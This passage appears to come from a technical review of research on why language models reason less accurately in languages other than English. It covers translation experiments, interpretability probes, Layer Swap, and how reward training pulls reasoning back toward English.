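If misreading is the main cause, models should do worst in the languages they translate worst. Kang and colleagues had five models translate a standard set of sentences from each language into English, and GPT-4.1 scored the translations from 0 to 100. For the same languages, Kang and colleagues divided each model's maths accuracy by its accuracy in its best language. The translation scores and these ratios had a correlation of 0.951.

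The correlation of 0.951 is stronger than the 0.45 that Hämmerl and colleagues found between translation quality and accuracy on *PluraMath*. Accuracy there was low in every language, which leaves less variation for translation quality to explain. The 0.951 also pools models of different sizes, and larger models are better at many things besides translation. A correlation cannot separate the effect of better translation from those other improvements, so the experiment that supplied the translation is better evidence.

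### Translating only the questions a model misreads

Kang and colleagues also ran a more practical test of whether misreading causes most of the errors. If it does, translating only the misread questions should recover most of the benefit of translating every question.

They first trained a small network to detect misreadings from the model's internal state at the end of its trace. For training, they labelled a question as misread if the model failed it normally but solved it when given the correct translation, and as understood if the model solved it normally. They left out questions that the model failed both ways. The training questions came from MGSM problems that are not in PolyMath.

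This detector had an F1 score of 63.7 out of 100 on Qwen3-4B's traces. Guessing based on how often each language causes trouble scored 41.0, asking Qwen3-4B whether it had understood scored 36.7, and asking GPT-4.1-mini to read the trace scored 55.7.

When the detector flagged a question, GPT-4.1 translated it and Qwen3-4B solved it again with the translation at the start of its trace. The table shows percentage accuracy at PolyMath's easiest level and the share of questions translated.

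| Language | No translation | Selective translation | Share translated | All translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 29.3 | 81.3 | 86.4 | 85.3 |
| Telugu | 69.9 | 77.1 | 37.9 | 80.5 |
| Bengali | 83.2 | 86.7 | 26.1 | 90.4 |
| Korean | 90.7 | 91.5 | 5.9 | 92.5 |
| English | 96.5 | 96.3 | 1.6 | 96.0 |
| Average of ten | 81.1 | 88.0 | 19.3 | 89.4 |

Selective translation recovered 6.9 of the 8.3 points available from translating everything. This supports the diagnosis of misreading, but it is weaker evidence for the detector. Translating every Swahili and Telugu question and leaving the other eight languages alone would mean translating 20% of the questions and would score 87.8%, practically the same result. The detector's advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which languages a model reads badly. It also worked fairly well in Wolof, which was not among its training languages.

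The gains were smaller on science questions from a short version of MMLU-ProX, where selective translation raised Qwen3-4B's average from 72.7% to 74.3% and full translation raised it to 76.5%. The average for gpt-oss-20b on those questions did not improve, since the model had misread few of them.

The method is also slow because the model finishes a whole trace before the detector gives a result, and then has to start again. Kang and colleagues found that the first 2,048 tokens of the trace were enough to reach 87.6%.

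### Teaching a model to ask for a translation

*Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) presents LUAR, a method that trains a model to call an outside translator in the middle of its reasoning trace when it is likely to misread the question.

They first estimated which training questions needed a translation. The model answered each question four times directly and four times with a correct English translation. If the model got at least two more answers right with the translation, they counted it as useful for that question.

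The first stage of training showed the model correct examples of both approaches, so that it learned how to call the translator. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with the rewards in this table.

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer with a translation that was useful | 1.1 |
| Right answer without a translation | 1.0 |
| Right answer with a translation that was not useful | 0.9 |
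| Wrong answer | 0 |

These small differences in reward changed the model's behaviour. With a reward for correct answers alone, the model called the translator more and more often during training. A fixed penalty per call discouraged it from doing so.

The training questions were in Arabic, Thai and Swahili. The next table shows Qwen3-4B's percentage accuracy at PolyMath's easiest level, with GPT-4.1 as the translator.

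| Language | Before training | After LUAR | Every question translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 32.5 | 89.6 | 84.8 |
| Zulu | 8.0 | 87.2 | 88.5 |
| Yoruba | 8.5 | 56.3 | 78.4 |
| Telugu | 66.7 | 68.0 | 81.9 |
| Bengali | 82.9 | 81.6 | 91.2 |
| Average of ten | 64.4 | 82.9 | 88.6 |

The Zulu result is the most striking because training included no Zulu. Translation would have added 15 points in Telugu and 8 in Bengali, but the trained model gained almost nothing in either, probably because it called the translator too rarely. It seems to have learned to detect questions it could hardly read, but not those it could partly read.

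On the science questions and the three easier of PolyMath's four levels, LUAR raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 54.4% while translating 20.3% of the questions. Translating every question gave 55.4%. Per question, LUAR cost less than half as much as translating everything and slightly less than the untrained model, partly because it wrote shorter traces.

Kang and Kim also trained Qwen3-4B with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems, without a translator. Its Swahili accuracy was 29.6%, slightly lower than before the training. Since more practice at solving problems didn't help, this is further evidence that the obstacle was reading them. LUAR passes the reading to a stronger model, so it can only help in languages that the translator, GPT-4.1 or another system, reads better than the model itself.

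### Korean questions and Korean steps

The same question arises for models that write ordinary steps instead of long traces. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (Ko, Son and Choi, 2025) introduces HRM8K, a set of 8,011 maths problems in matching Korean and English versions. It tests models on Korean questions with Korean steps, Korean questions with English steps, and English questions with English steps. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

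| Model | Korean question, Korean steps | Korean question, English steps | English question, English steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 16 | 21 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 40 | 41 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 58 | 60 | 63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28 | 26 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 45 | 45 | 55 |

Switching only the reasoning steps to English added an average of 1 point, and switching the question as well added 11 more. Ko and colleagues conclude that the gap comes mainly from difficulty understanding Korean, and that asking for English steps does little to close it.

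Some of the 11 points may come from the model having seen the English wording in training, since most of the problems come from well-known English tests that have been public for years. The set also contains 1,428 problems from Korean exams and competitions, and Ko and colleagues found no exact match for these in a large collection of Korean web text. On these problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 11.8% with Korean steps, 16.7% with English steps and 21.1% with everything in English, so switching the steps to English and then the question too helped about equally. On GSM8K, English steps lowered accuracy by a point and English questions raised it by 16. The Korean problems are also much harder, which may be why the language of the steps mattered more there.

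They then trained Qwen2.5-7B to break a Korean question down in English, solve it in English and translate the solution into Korean. After training on about 130,000 examples, its accuracy on the Korean questions rose from 39.5% to 50.4%, close to the 51.1% it had reached in English before the training. Its accuracy on English MGSM problems hardly changed (90.8% before and 90.0% after), so the gain came from handling Korean better rather than from better maths.

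A further experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model complicates their conclusion. They trained several versions on 50,000 examples each, varying the language of the stages. Without a separate stage for understanding the question, the version that solved problems in Korean scored 36.5% and the one that solved them in English scored 43.3%. Adding a stage for understanding the question in English raised the second score only to 44.4%. So even after training had improved the model's handling of Korean questions, solving in English instead of Korean raised the score by about 7 points, a larger gain than in most of the untrained models.

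### What English traces hide

The three-stage method works because the model reasons in English. Kang and colleagues checked that the traces were mostly English, and they list this as a limitation of their study. They use "reasoning" to mean reasoning in English about a question in another language, so their 6.4 points for Swahili don't measure how well Qwen3-4B would reason in Swahili.

Studies that attribute the gap to the language of reasoning measured a different loss from studies that attribute it to misreading. Barua and colleagues found an average loss of 28.8 points on competition problems when they switched the reasoning trace out of English, while Kang and colleagues kept the trace in English and corrected how the model read the question. The results are compatible because a Swahili speaker who accepts an English trace loses accuracy mainly when the model misreads the question,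 while one who needs a Swahili trace loses accuracy to weaker reasoning as well.

Misreading also affects models that reason in Swahili. According to *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), models trained to reason in one language other than English still scored higher on English questions, and this advantage was about four times as large for a Swahili model as for models of European languages.

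Misreading is also the most likely explanation for the largest gap in recent tests of leading models, GPT-5's 50-point shortfall in Twi on *MGSM-Pro*. The prompts in that experiment told models to write their steps in English for every language, and switching DeepSeek-V3 to Twi steps changed its accuracy by only 0.3 points. But Kang and colleagues tested neither Twi nor any model as strong as GPT-5, and in their results misunderstanding accounted for the smallest share of the gap in the model that read Swahili best. A direct test would be to give GPT-5 the English version of each Twi question and measure how much its accuracy recovers.

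### Details that English reasoning loses

Reasoning in English makes the model translate the question first, and it can't recover a detail it drops in translation unless it checks the original. Saji and colleagues give an example in Hindi. Mike had five pen pals and has stopped writing to two of them. The other three each send him two five-page letters a week, and he writes the same amount back, at six minutes a page. He therefore spends 3 × 2 × 5 × 6 = 180 minutes a week writing, or three hours. QwQ-32B answered correctly when it reasoned in Hindi, but when it reasoned in English it lost the fact that he writes two letters to each person, and answered two hours.

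Saji and colleagues call such cases "lost in translation". In low-resource languages, these cases made up 44% of the model's wrong answers on the GPQA science questions, compared with 77% on MGSM. The smaller share on GPQA is to be expected, because its questions are harder and a model can go wrong in more ways after understanding them.

These shares do not show that reasoning in Hindi would have prevented the errors. GPT-4o-mini classified the errors from only the question and the English trace, judging whether the trace had omitted or mistranslated something, not whether the model would have understood the sentence while reasoning in Hindi. A model that misreads a Hindi sentence when translating it may misread it just as badly without translating. The classification is also only moderately reliable. It matched human judgement in 77% of 150 cases, a kappa of 0.54 (where 0 is chance agreement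 and 1 is perfect).

Translation sometimes loses a detail that native reasoning keeps, as in the pen-pal problem, but such cases are probably a minority, since English reasoning was more accurate overall.

### English-like states inside the model

A model might also use something like English in its internal processing without writing any. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, using the three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English.

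A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies this conversion to the output of earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur" with its translation left blank. They chose words whose Chinese and English versions are both single tokens, so that they could follow the probability of each through the layers. In the first half of the layers, neither version had noticeable probability. In the middle layers, the probability of the English "flower" rose sharply. The Chinese word overtook it later and became clearly dominant only in the last five layers. The pattern held for all three model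 sizes, and also when the task was to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts rather than words in any language, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to others because English dominated the training text. They don't think the model translates into English and then starts again.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, extended the test to whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. For each word a model wrote, they checked whether its English equivalent had appeared in the intermediate layers. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, the widest range of the four. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but small grammatical words in Llama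 and Aya mostly did not.

The logit lens shows only which words are near the model's internal states, so Schut and colleagues also changed those states. They computed steering vectors, each of which is the difference between the internal states for contrasting texts, such as sentences about love and about hate. Adding a vector while the model writes pushes the text towards the topic. Vectors made from English sentences steered French or Mandarin output more reliably than vectors made from French or Mandarin sentences, so the English-like states influence what the model writes.

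These experiments make the first stage in Kang and colleagues' account more plausible. If a model does much of its processing in states close to English, it has to map a Swahili question to the right English-like state, and it may reach the wrong one if it understands Swahili poorly. But neither study measured accuracy on maths problems or included an African language, so they cannot show how much of the Swahili gap arises this way.

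*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) tested agents that use software tools on tasks in Indian languages. About 99% of their written reasoning was in plain Latin characters, even when the task was in Devanagari, Tamil or Odia script. Telling the agents to reason in the language of the task worked less than 1% of the time. Removing the English reasoning made their behaviour less consistent between languages, especially in the models that used English most. This drop in consistency appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the length of the reasoning traces. Without that adjustment, every way of removing the English seemed to help.

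### Strengthening weak features

The experiments on understanding do not show whether a model that reads a question correctly then uses its full ability when reasoning in Korean or Thai. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, propose that it does not, because it has the necessary skills but activates them too weakly in these languages.

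The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as quantity or equality. The researchers took problems that a model solved in English but failed in Korean when it wrote its steps in the language of the question. They identified features that were prominent in the correct English solutions but never in the failed Korean ones, then strengthened those features while the model wrote its Korean steps.

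Of the 28 features examined for English and Korean, 25 were active in both languages, though generally more weakly in Korean. One feature linked to quantities peaked at 63.6 in English and 28.0 in Korean.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with English as the source of the features. Recovery is the share of the gap with English that steering closed.

| Model and test | English | Language | Without steering | With steering | Recovery |
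|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH500 | 56.9 | Korean | 49.2 | 52.4 | 42% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MATH500 | 56.9 | Thai | 48.2 | 49.2 | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MGSM | 89.6 | Swahili | 75.6 | 79.2 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MGSM | 95.2 | Korean | 79.6 | 80.0 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MGSM | 95.2 | Swahili | 15.2 | 19.6 | 6% |

Song and colleagues summarise the effect as closing 25% to 33% of the gap. That range applies to Gemma on the two maths tests, averaged over languages. On psychology questions from MMLU-ProX, steering with English features closed 2% to 14% of Gemma's gap.

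The gains are also small, at 3 to 11 more correct answers per language on this 311-problem version of MATH500. As a check, the researchers strengthened the same number of random features. This lowered Gemma's accuracy in Thai and Korean but raised it to 52.3% in Vietnamese, above the 51.8% from the chosen features. They also chose the features for each benchmark using the models' right and wrong answers on that same benchmark, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

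A different check is more convincing. Weakening the chosen features while Gemma solved English problems lowered its accuracy from 56.9% to between 50.2% and 54.0%, depending on the set of features. Weakening random features left it at 55% or slightly above, so the chosen features seem to take part in solving the problems.

The steering changed only the tokens the model wrote, not how it processed the question, so any real gain must come from what happens after the first reading. This is some evidence of a weakness in reasoning that is separate from misreading. But steering did little to close the largest gap. It recovered 4.4 of the 80 points between Qwen2.5-7B's English and Swahili accuracy, whereas a correct translation restored 58.7 of the 67.2 points that Qwen3-4B had lost in Swahili.

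## Can training remove the cost of reasoning in other languages?

Training can make reasoning in other languages much more accurate, but on hard maths it has so far narrowed the gap with English without closing it. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on hundreds of thousands of solutions in one language, scored on average only 1.9 to 3.5 points lower when reasoning in that language than in English, but still 12 points lower on competition problems in Swahili. Reinforcement learning can undo this progress because it favours whichever language produces more correct answers.

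### More maths or more languages

Developers first pretrain a model to predict a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Barua and colleagues tested how pretraining affects later reasoning by fine-tuning three of Alibaba's pretrained models on the same 20,000 English reasoning traces.

Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 18 trillion tokens in 29 languages. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is the same model trained on a further trillion tokens of maths in English and Chinese. Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The table gives percentage accuracy on the 500 competition problems of MATH-500, first with English steps and then with native-language steps.

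| Pretrained model | French | Thai | Telugu | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.6 → 67.2 | 87.0 → 28.6 | 74.2 → 9.4 | 50.4 → 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 90.6 → 21.2 | 88.6 → 11.6 | 80.8 → 3.6 | 45.0 → 0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 94.4 → 89.2 | 91.6 → 77.4 | 90.2 → 30.0 | 71.4 → 21.2 |

The extra maths training data slightly improved reasoning in English for questions in most languages, but badly damaged reasoning in the question's own language. Accuracy fell by 46 points with French steps and by 36 points with Chinese steps, even though the extra data included Chinese text.

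Some of this loss in accuracy came from responses that switched out of the required language, which Barua and colleagues mark as wrong. On AIME problems, the maths model often wrote a few sentences in French and then switched to English. It rarely reached the right answer after switching, so marking these responses on their answers alone would have raised its score only slightly.

Qwen3-8B-Base did better than Qwen2.5-7B with both kinds of steps. Barua and colleagues credit its broad language coverage, which is plausible, but it was also trained on twice as much text and more reasoning material, so the comparison cannot separate these causes.

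### A thousand translated solutions

Few people have written long reasoning traces in Telugu or Swahili, so Barua and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate 1,000 English traces by DeepSeek-R1 into nine languages. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base on each translation and, for comparison, other copies on the 1,000 English originals and on the larger set of 20,000 English traces. The table shows percentage accuracy with native steps on MMLU-ProX, the multiple-choice test of many subjects.

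| Language | 1,000 English traces | 20,000 English traces | 1,000 translated traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 31.0 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| Thai | 29.3 | 52.9 | 49.1 |
| Marathi | 14.6 | 31.5 | 40.0 |
| Telugu | 12.8 | 15.5 | 34.0 |
| Swahili | 8.2 | 13.9 | 26.5 |

In the three low-resource languages, 1,000 translated traces worked better than 20,000 English ones. In French and Thai, the English set worked better, but only because it was larger, as the first column shows.

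The researchers also tried forcing DeepSeek-R1 to write new traces in each language, which might have avoided the unnatural phrasing of translations. Averaged over three tests, the translated traces gave better results in every language except Marathi.

This training did not recover most of the accuracy lost on hard problems. On AIME problems in Telugu, training on translated traces raised accuracy from 3.3% to 15.3% when the model reasoned in Telugu. The copy of the model trained on 20,000 English traces scored 34.0% on the same questions when it reasoned in English.

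### Hundreds of thousands of examples per language

A thousand traces may be too few. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) used about 500,000 examples per language, with traces of up to 32,768 tokens. About three quarters of the examples were maths and code. They used Google's Gemma 3 27B to translate the examples from English into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili.

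The translator repeated itself on long texts and sometimes dropped the reasoning trace while still translating the question and answer. The researchers therefore split each example into pieces of about 2,000 tokens and translated them one at a time, which made the traces less coherent overall.

They then fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-8B-Base for each language, training each on about 10 billion tokens. For Swahili, for example, both versions learned from Swahili questions and answers, but one learned from Swahili reasoning traces and the other from English ones. This is fairer than comparing a Swahili model with an English one, because the English model would have had no practice with Swahili questions.

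The table shows accuracy in per cent, first for the version with native-language steps and then for the one with English steps. The five tests are the repaired MGSM from Peter and colleagues, a short version of Global-MMLU, the GPQA science questions, AIME and a coding test.

| Language | Average of five tests | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 → 75.0 | 55.7 → 62.8 |
| German | 72.6 → 75.7 | 54.6 → 62.1 |
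| Spanish | 72.4 → 74.3 | 56.1 → 61.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 → 73.9 | 53.9 → 59.1 |
| Swahili | 67.0 → 70.5 | 47.7 → 59.7 |

The native reasoning gap averages 1.9 to 3.5 points. On AIME, it is 5 to 7.5 points in the four high-resource languages and 12 in Swahili. On school maths in Swahili, however, the version with Swahili steps scored higher, at 93.2% against 89.7%.

### Why earlier gaps were larger

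Most earlier experiments forced a model to change language without training it to do so, or trained it on very little text in the new language. The native versions here had at least 400 times as many examples as the models that Barua and colleagues trained on translated traces.

The figures also come from different tests. Barua and colleagues measured their 28.8-point gap on AIME alone, whereas the gaps of 1.9 to 3.5 points also cover school maths and coding, where the differences are small. A closer comparison uses the same pretrained model on the same AIME problems. Lasbordes and colleagues estimate that the earlier fine-tuning experiment left a gap of about 17 points in French, and that theirs left 7. More training therefore removed over half of the gap, a large improvement but less than the tenfold one the headline figures suggest.

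The two Swahili versions were not perfectly matched. Swahili text needs more tokens, so more of the native examples exceeded the length limit and were removed. The native version learned from about 401,000 distinct examples and the English-reasoning version from 468,000. The removed examples were the longest and probably included many hard maths problems, so their absence may explain part of the 12-point gap on AIME.

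Lasbordes and colleagues regard their gaps as an upper bound because translation errors harm the native versions most, so better translations should narrow the gaps. That holds for this set-up, but the main results all come from one model family at one size, and other models could have larger gaps. A smaller French experiment with the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 gave a similar gap of 1.9 points. Swahili was the only low-resource language, and Qwen3's pretraining had covered it. Every trace was originally in English, so the experiment shows how well a model can reason in translated English, which may differ from how a Swahili-speaking mathematician would set out a solution.

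### Swahili questions or Swahili steps?

Misreading the question is the main problem when models reason in English. Lasbordes and colleagues could test whether it also matters for a model that reasons in Swahili, because their Swahili version keeps reasoning in Swahili even when the question is in English. The table also includes the version that reasons in English, to compare the effect of changing the language of the question with that of changing the language of the reasoning. Accuracy is in per cent.

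| Test | Swahili question, Swahili steps | Swahili question, English steps | English question, Swahili steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (MGSM) | 93.2 | 89.7 | 95.0 |
| School and professional subjects (Global-MMLU) | 62.0 | 66.0 | 79.0 |
| Science (GPQA) | 49.4 | 52.7 | 51.9 |
| Competition maths (AIME) | 47.7 | 59.7 | 51.6 |
| Coding | 82.7 | 84.5 | 84.7 |
| Average | 67.0 | 70.5 | 72.4 |

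On average, English questions helped more than English steps, but the reverse was true on AIME. An English question added 17 points on Global-MMLU and English steps added 4, while on AIME the question added 4 and the steps added 12. After heavy training, then, the main obstacle is reading when a question depends on knowledge and vocabulary, and reasoning when it needs a long derivation. Poor translations in the Swahili test may account for some of the 17 points.

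For the other native versions, English questions added an average of 1.3 to 1.4 points in Spanish, German and French, and 3.7 in Chinese.

### Copying the middle layers

Lasbordes and colleagues then reduced the remaining gap without further training. They noticed that fine-tuning had changed some parts of the model in much the same way in every language.

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, numbered from 0. For each layer, the researchers subtracted the weights (the layer's parameters) before fine-tuning from the weights after it. The result, Δ, is a list of changes. They compared the changes for two languages, A and B, using cosine similarity:

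similarity = (Δ_A · Δ_B) / (|Δ_A| |Δ_B|)

A value of 1 means the two sets of changes point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average similarity over all 15 pairs of the six languages, including English, was low in the first and last layers and about 0.6 in layers 13 to 22. The researchers conclude that the middle layers do reasoning that depends little on language, while the outer layers handle the language itself.

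Layer Swap uses this division. It takes a version trained to reason in French and replaces its layers 13 to 22 with the same layers from the version trained in English. The outer layers still come from the French version, so the model reads and writes French. When the researchers copied layers beyond 22, the traces switched to English. For Chinese, copying layers 13 to 22 made about 60% of traces switch to English, so they stopped at layer 20.

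The table shows the native reasoning gap in points, before and after the swap.

| Language | Average of five tests | Share of average gap closed | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.7 → 0.3 | 89% | 7.1 → 3.7 |
| German | 3.1 → 0.5 | 83% | 7.5 → 3.8 |
| Spanish | 1.9 → -0.5 | all | 5.2 → 2.8 |
| Chinese | 3.1 → 2.3 | 27% | 5.2 → 3.9 |
| Swahili | 3.5 → 1.4 | 60% | 12.0 → 9.3 |

The method works less well on hard problems than the averages suggest. After the swap, the French model beat the English-reasoning version on school maths (97.4% against 94.5%) and coding, which offset its still lower score on AIME. In Swahili, the swap closed less than a quarter of the AIME gap.

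The researchers chose which layers to copy by comparing scores on the French tests, so the French result may be slightly inflated. The German, Spanish and Swahili models used the same layers without any such tuning, so their gains are more convincing.

Copying layers from the German or Chinese version into the French one did not help. Lasbordes and colleagues take this as a sign that the English version has a stronger reasoning core, because pretraining had already tied these layers to English. A simpler possibility is that the English version's middle layers are better because it was the only version trained on original traces instead of machine translations.

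A swap might also bring in English assumptions, so the researchers tested the models on Global-PIQA, a set of common-sense questions written by native speakers, many about local customs. The swapped models did about as well as the native ones. Native-language reasoning steps had no clear advantage over English ones on these questions either.

### How rewards can bring English back

All the training described so far has the model imitate written solutions. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model for good attempts of its own. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely.

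Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Korean question, four with English steps and four with Korean ones. Three of the English attempts and one of the Korean attempts are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.5, so each correct attempt scores +0.5 relative to the average and each wrong one -0.5. The English attempts total +1 and the Korean ones -1. The update therefore makes English steps more likely, even though the reward depends only on the answer. The next group of attempts will probably contain more English steps, which reinforces the shift.

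*Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) describes this effect and finds that harder problems speed it up because they widen the accuracy gap between English and Korean steps. The researchers trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and tested them on Korean questions from Global-MMLU. The version trained on the hardest problems was the most accurate, so a developer choosing by accuracy alone would have picked it, but only 23.4% of the tokens it wrote were Korean.

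English may also make training more stable. In *IRIS* (2026), rewards stayed flat or fell when researchers trained a model on Hindi or Marathi problems alone, and rose steadily when they added English problems. They conclude that English is necessary for stable training of this kind. Reward curves in two languages are too little evidence for that claim, and a much larger experiment suggests otherwise.

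### Rewarding the language of the steps

A developer can counter the drift by rewarding the model for reasoning in the intended language as well as for answering correctly. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained separate copies in 11 languages, using automatically generated puzzles that got harder as the model improved.

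A correct answer earned one point, plus half a point if it followed the format and another half point if the reasoning was in the desired language. The desired language was English in one set of runs and the language of the question in the other.

In the languages they had trained in, models given the language reward reasoned in the native language in 94.9% of attempts. Reasoning natively lowered scores by an average of 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. Scores fell more in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese. Some losses were much larger than average, such as the smallest Gemma model's drop of over 10 points on school maths in Spanish, Thai and Swahili.

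These averages leave out the hardest cases, the languages that a model almost never reasons in. Rewards have little effect on such languages, as Jinnai found with Japanese, so Dobler and colleagues used the native reward only where at least 2.5% of a model's initial traces were in the target language. For most of the Qwen3 models that had already learned to reason in English, only Chinese met this threshold.

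Training on puzzles in one language also improved results in others. When the models reasoned in English, training on Swahili puzzles raised accuracy on Swahili puzzles by 32.2 points, and training on English puzzles raised it by 17.3. On French puzzles, training on Spanish puzzles helped almost as much as training on French ones. Models trained only on Telugu or Bengali puzzles improved by over 30 points in those languages, so the training problems don't always need to be in English, although these models did write their steps in English.

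The same training damaged other skills in some models. Qwen3-8B, which had learned long reasoning before the experiment, lost an average of 14 points on the harder levels of PolyMath in its training language and 18 in other languages. Training on English puzzles mostly avoided this loss. Qwen3 models trained on Swahili or Telugu puzzles also became much worse at tasks with English content but remained good in their training language, so a developer who tested only in that language would miss the decline.

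Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration once, all with the same settings, and note that careful tuning might reduce the losses. Their tasks were all puzzles with checkable answers, so the small native reasoning gap may not hold for ordinary requests.

### A model that keeps thinking in Greek

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, expected training with rewards to weaken the models' habit of reasoning in Greek, but it did not. They fine-tuned four open models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on about 118,000 examples, half of which included reasoning traces. A language model wrote most of the traces in Greek from scratch, and the researchers kept a trace only if its final answer was correct. Both researchers work for Sophea AI, a company in Athens that releases the resulting models.

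Before training, the two most closely measured models, from Alibaba and OpenAI, produced no reasoning traces in Greek on 5,156 Greek questions. After training, all four models reasoned in Greek on 97% to 98% of the questions.

The effect on accuracy is harder to determine. The Qwen model scored 80.6% before fine-tuning and 73.7% after. But three training runs of one configuration, differing only in random seed, scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on a smaller test. The researchers therefore treat the 6.9-point drop as indistinguishable from noise.

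That is fair for a single model, but all four models lost accuracy on all three parts of the test (maths, common sense and logic), and twelve losses out of twelve are unlikely to be chance. Much of the loss came from answers that left out the requested final line. Among Qwen's answers that included it, maths accuracy was almost unchanged, at 95.8% against 96.0%, but common sense fell from 82.8% to 78.8%. In a separate check on identical questions, changing only the language of the trace made a difference of just 1.4 points.

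This noise also affects the results of Lasbordes and colleagues. They averaged many answers from each model, which reduces random variation between answers but not between training runs. Their gaps of 2 to 3 points would be weak evidence in one language. Their case depends on the gaps going in the same direction in all five languages, and on the larger gaps on AIME.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos then applied GRPO to the fine-tuned Qwen model. One run rewarded correct answers, the right format and finishing in time, but not the choice of language. The share of traces in Greek stayed at 98.2%. The share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24.1% to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards changed almost nothing.

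The starting point probably explains why English did not return. If 98% of traces are in Greek, only about one in seven groups of eight attempts contains a trace in another language, so GRPO has few English attempts to reinforce. In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, the model was still producing traces in both languages. The Greek run also used only 2,000 prompts, and the model might have drifted back to English if training had continued. Together, the results suggest that developers should train a model by imitation to reason in the native language before using rewards.

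Training can make the habit of reasoning in Greek too strong. An earlier Qwen version trained only on Greek traces never followed instructions to reason in English about a Greek question. Training on matched Greek and English pairs raised this to 45% of traces, but the two NVIDIA models never followed the instruction. Token use also varied. Greek needs about 2.4 times as many tokens per word as English, but the fine-tuned Qwen wrote much shorter traces and used a third as many tokens as before, while the OpenAI model used 1.6 times as many.

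### Southeast Asian languages

*Native Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Low-Resource Southeast Asian Languages* (Lim, Tjhi and Chieu, 2026) uses translated reasoning traces to train models in languages they almost never reasoned in. A copy of the model being trained answers a maths question, usually reasoning in English. A second model translates that reasoning into, for example, Tamil, and the model being trained learns to produce the Tamil version followed by the original answer.

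A second training goal is to keep the model's internal state at the end of the Tamil trace close to its state at the end of the English one, so that it starts its answer from a similar state whichever language it reasoned in. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two states, h_S and h_T, so it is zero when they point in the same direction.

The researchers trained three models on 70,000 questions in Chinese, English, Filipino, Indonesian, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The table gives average results, in per cent, on the 2025 AIME problems in these languages before and after training.

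| Model | Correct, any trace language | Correct, with the trace in the requested language | Traces in the requested language |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 23.2 → 18.6 | 6.8 → 14.4 | 27.4 → 89.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.0 → 69.0 | 18.9 → 42.5 | 26.9 → 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.6 → 60.9 | 17.8 → 47.5 | 24.0 → 86.0 |

Lim and colleagues emphasise the middle column, which more than doubles for every model. Much of that rise reflects only the change of language, because a correct answer with an English trace counts as a failure. The training helps someone who needs a readable Tamil trace, but someone who wants only the answer would do better with the original 8-billion-parameter model. The 4-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy but still reasoned in another language about 40% of the time.

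### Irish questions and English steps

Training can also leave the reasoning in English and improve how the model handles the question and the answer. In *Reasoning Transfer for an Extremely Low-Resource and Endangered Language*, Tran, O'Sullivan and Nguyen (2026) fine-tuned models to read a question in a low-resource language such as Irish, reason in English and answer in the language of the question. They report improvements of up to 28.33% over other methods on maths benchmarks, and released LC2024, the first maths benchmark in Irish.

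Their reasoning resembles that of Ko and colleagues, who trained a model to handle Korean questions through English. A language with very little text can have enough examples to teach a model to read it, but probably not enough to teach it long derivations as well. The Swahili results support this choice for hard maths, where English steps still added 12 points after heavy training in Swahili. The drawback is that an Irish speaker would get an answer in Irish but reasoning in English.

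### Reasoning without words

A more radical approach would remove the choice of language. At each step, a model could pass its internal state to the next step as a continuous vector, a long list of numbers, and write words only for the final response. Lim and colleagues cite one such design, JEPA-Reasoner, which separates reasoning from writing tokens.

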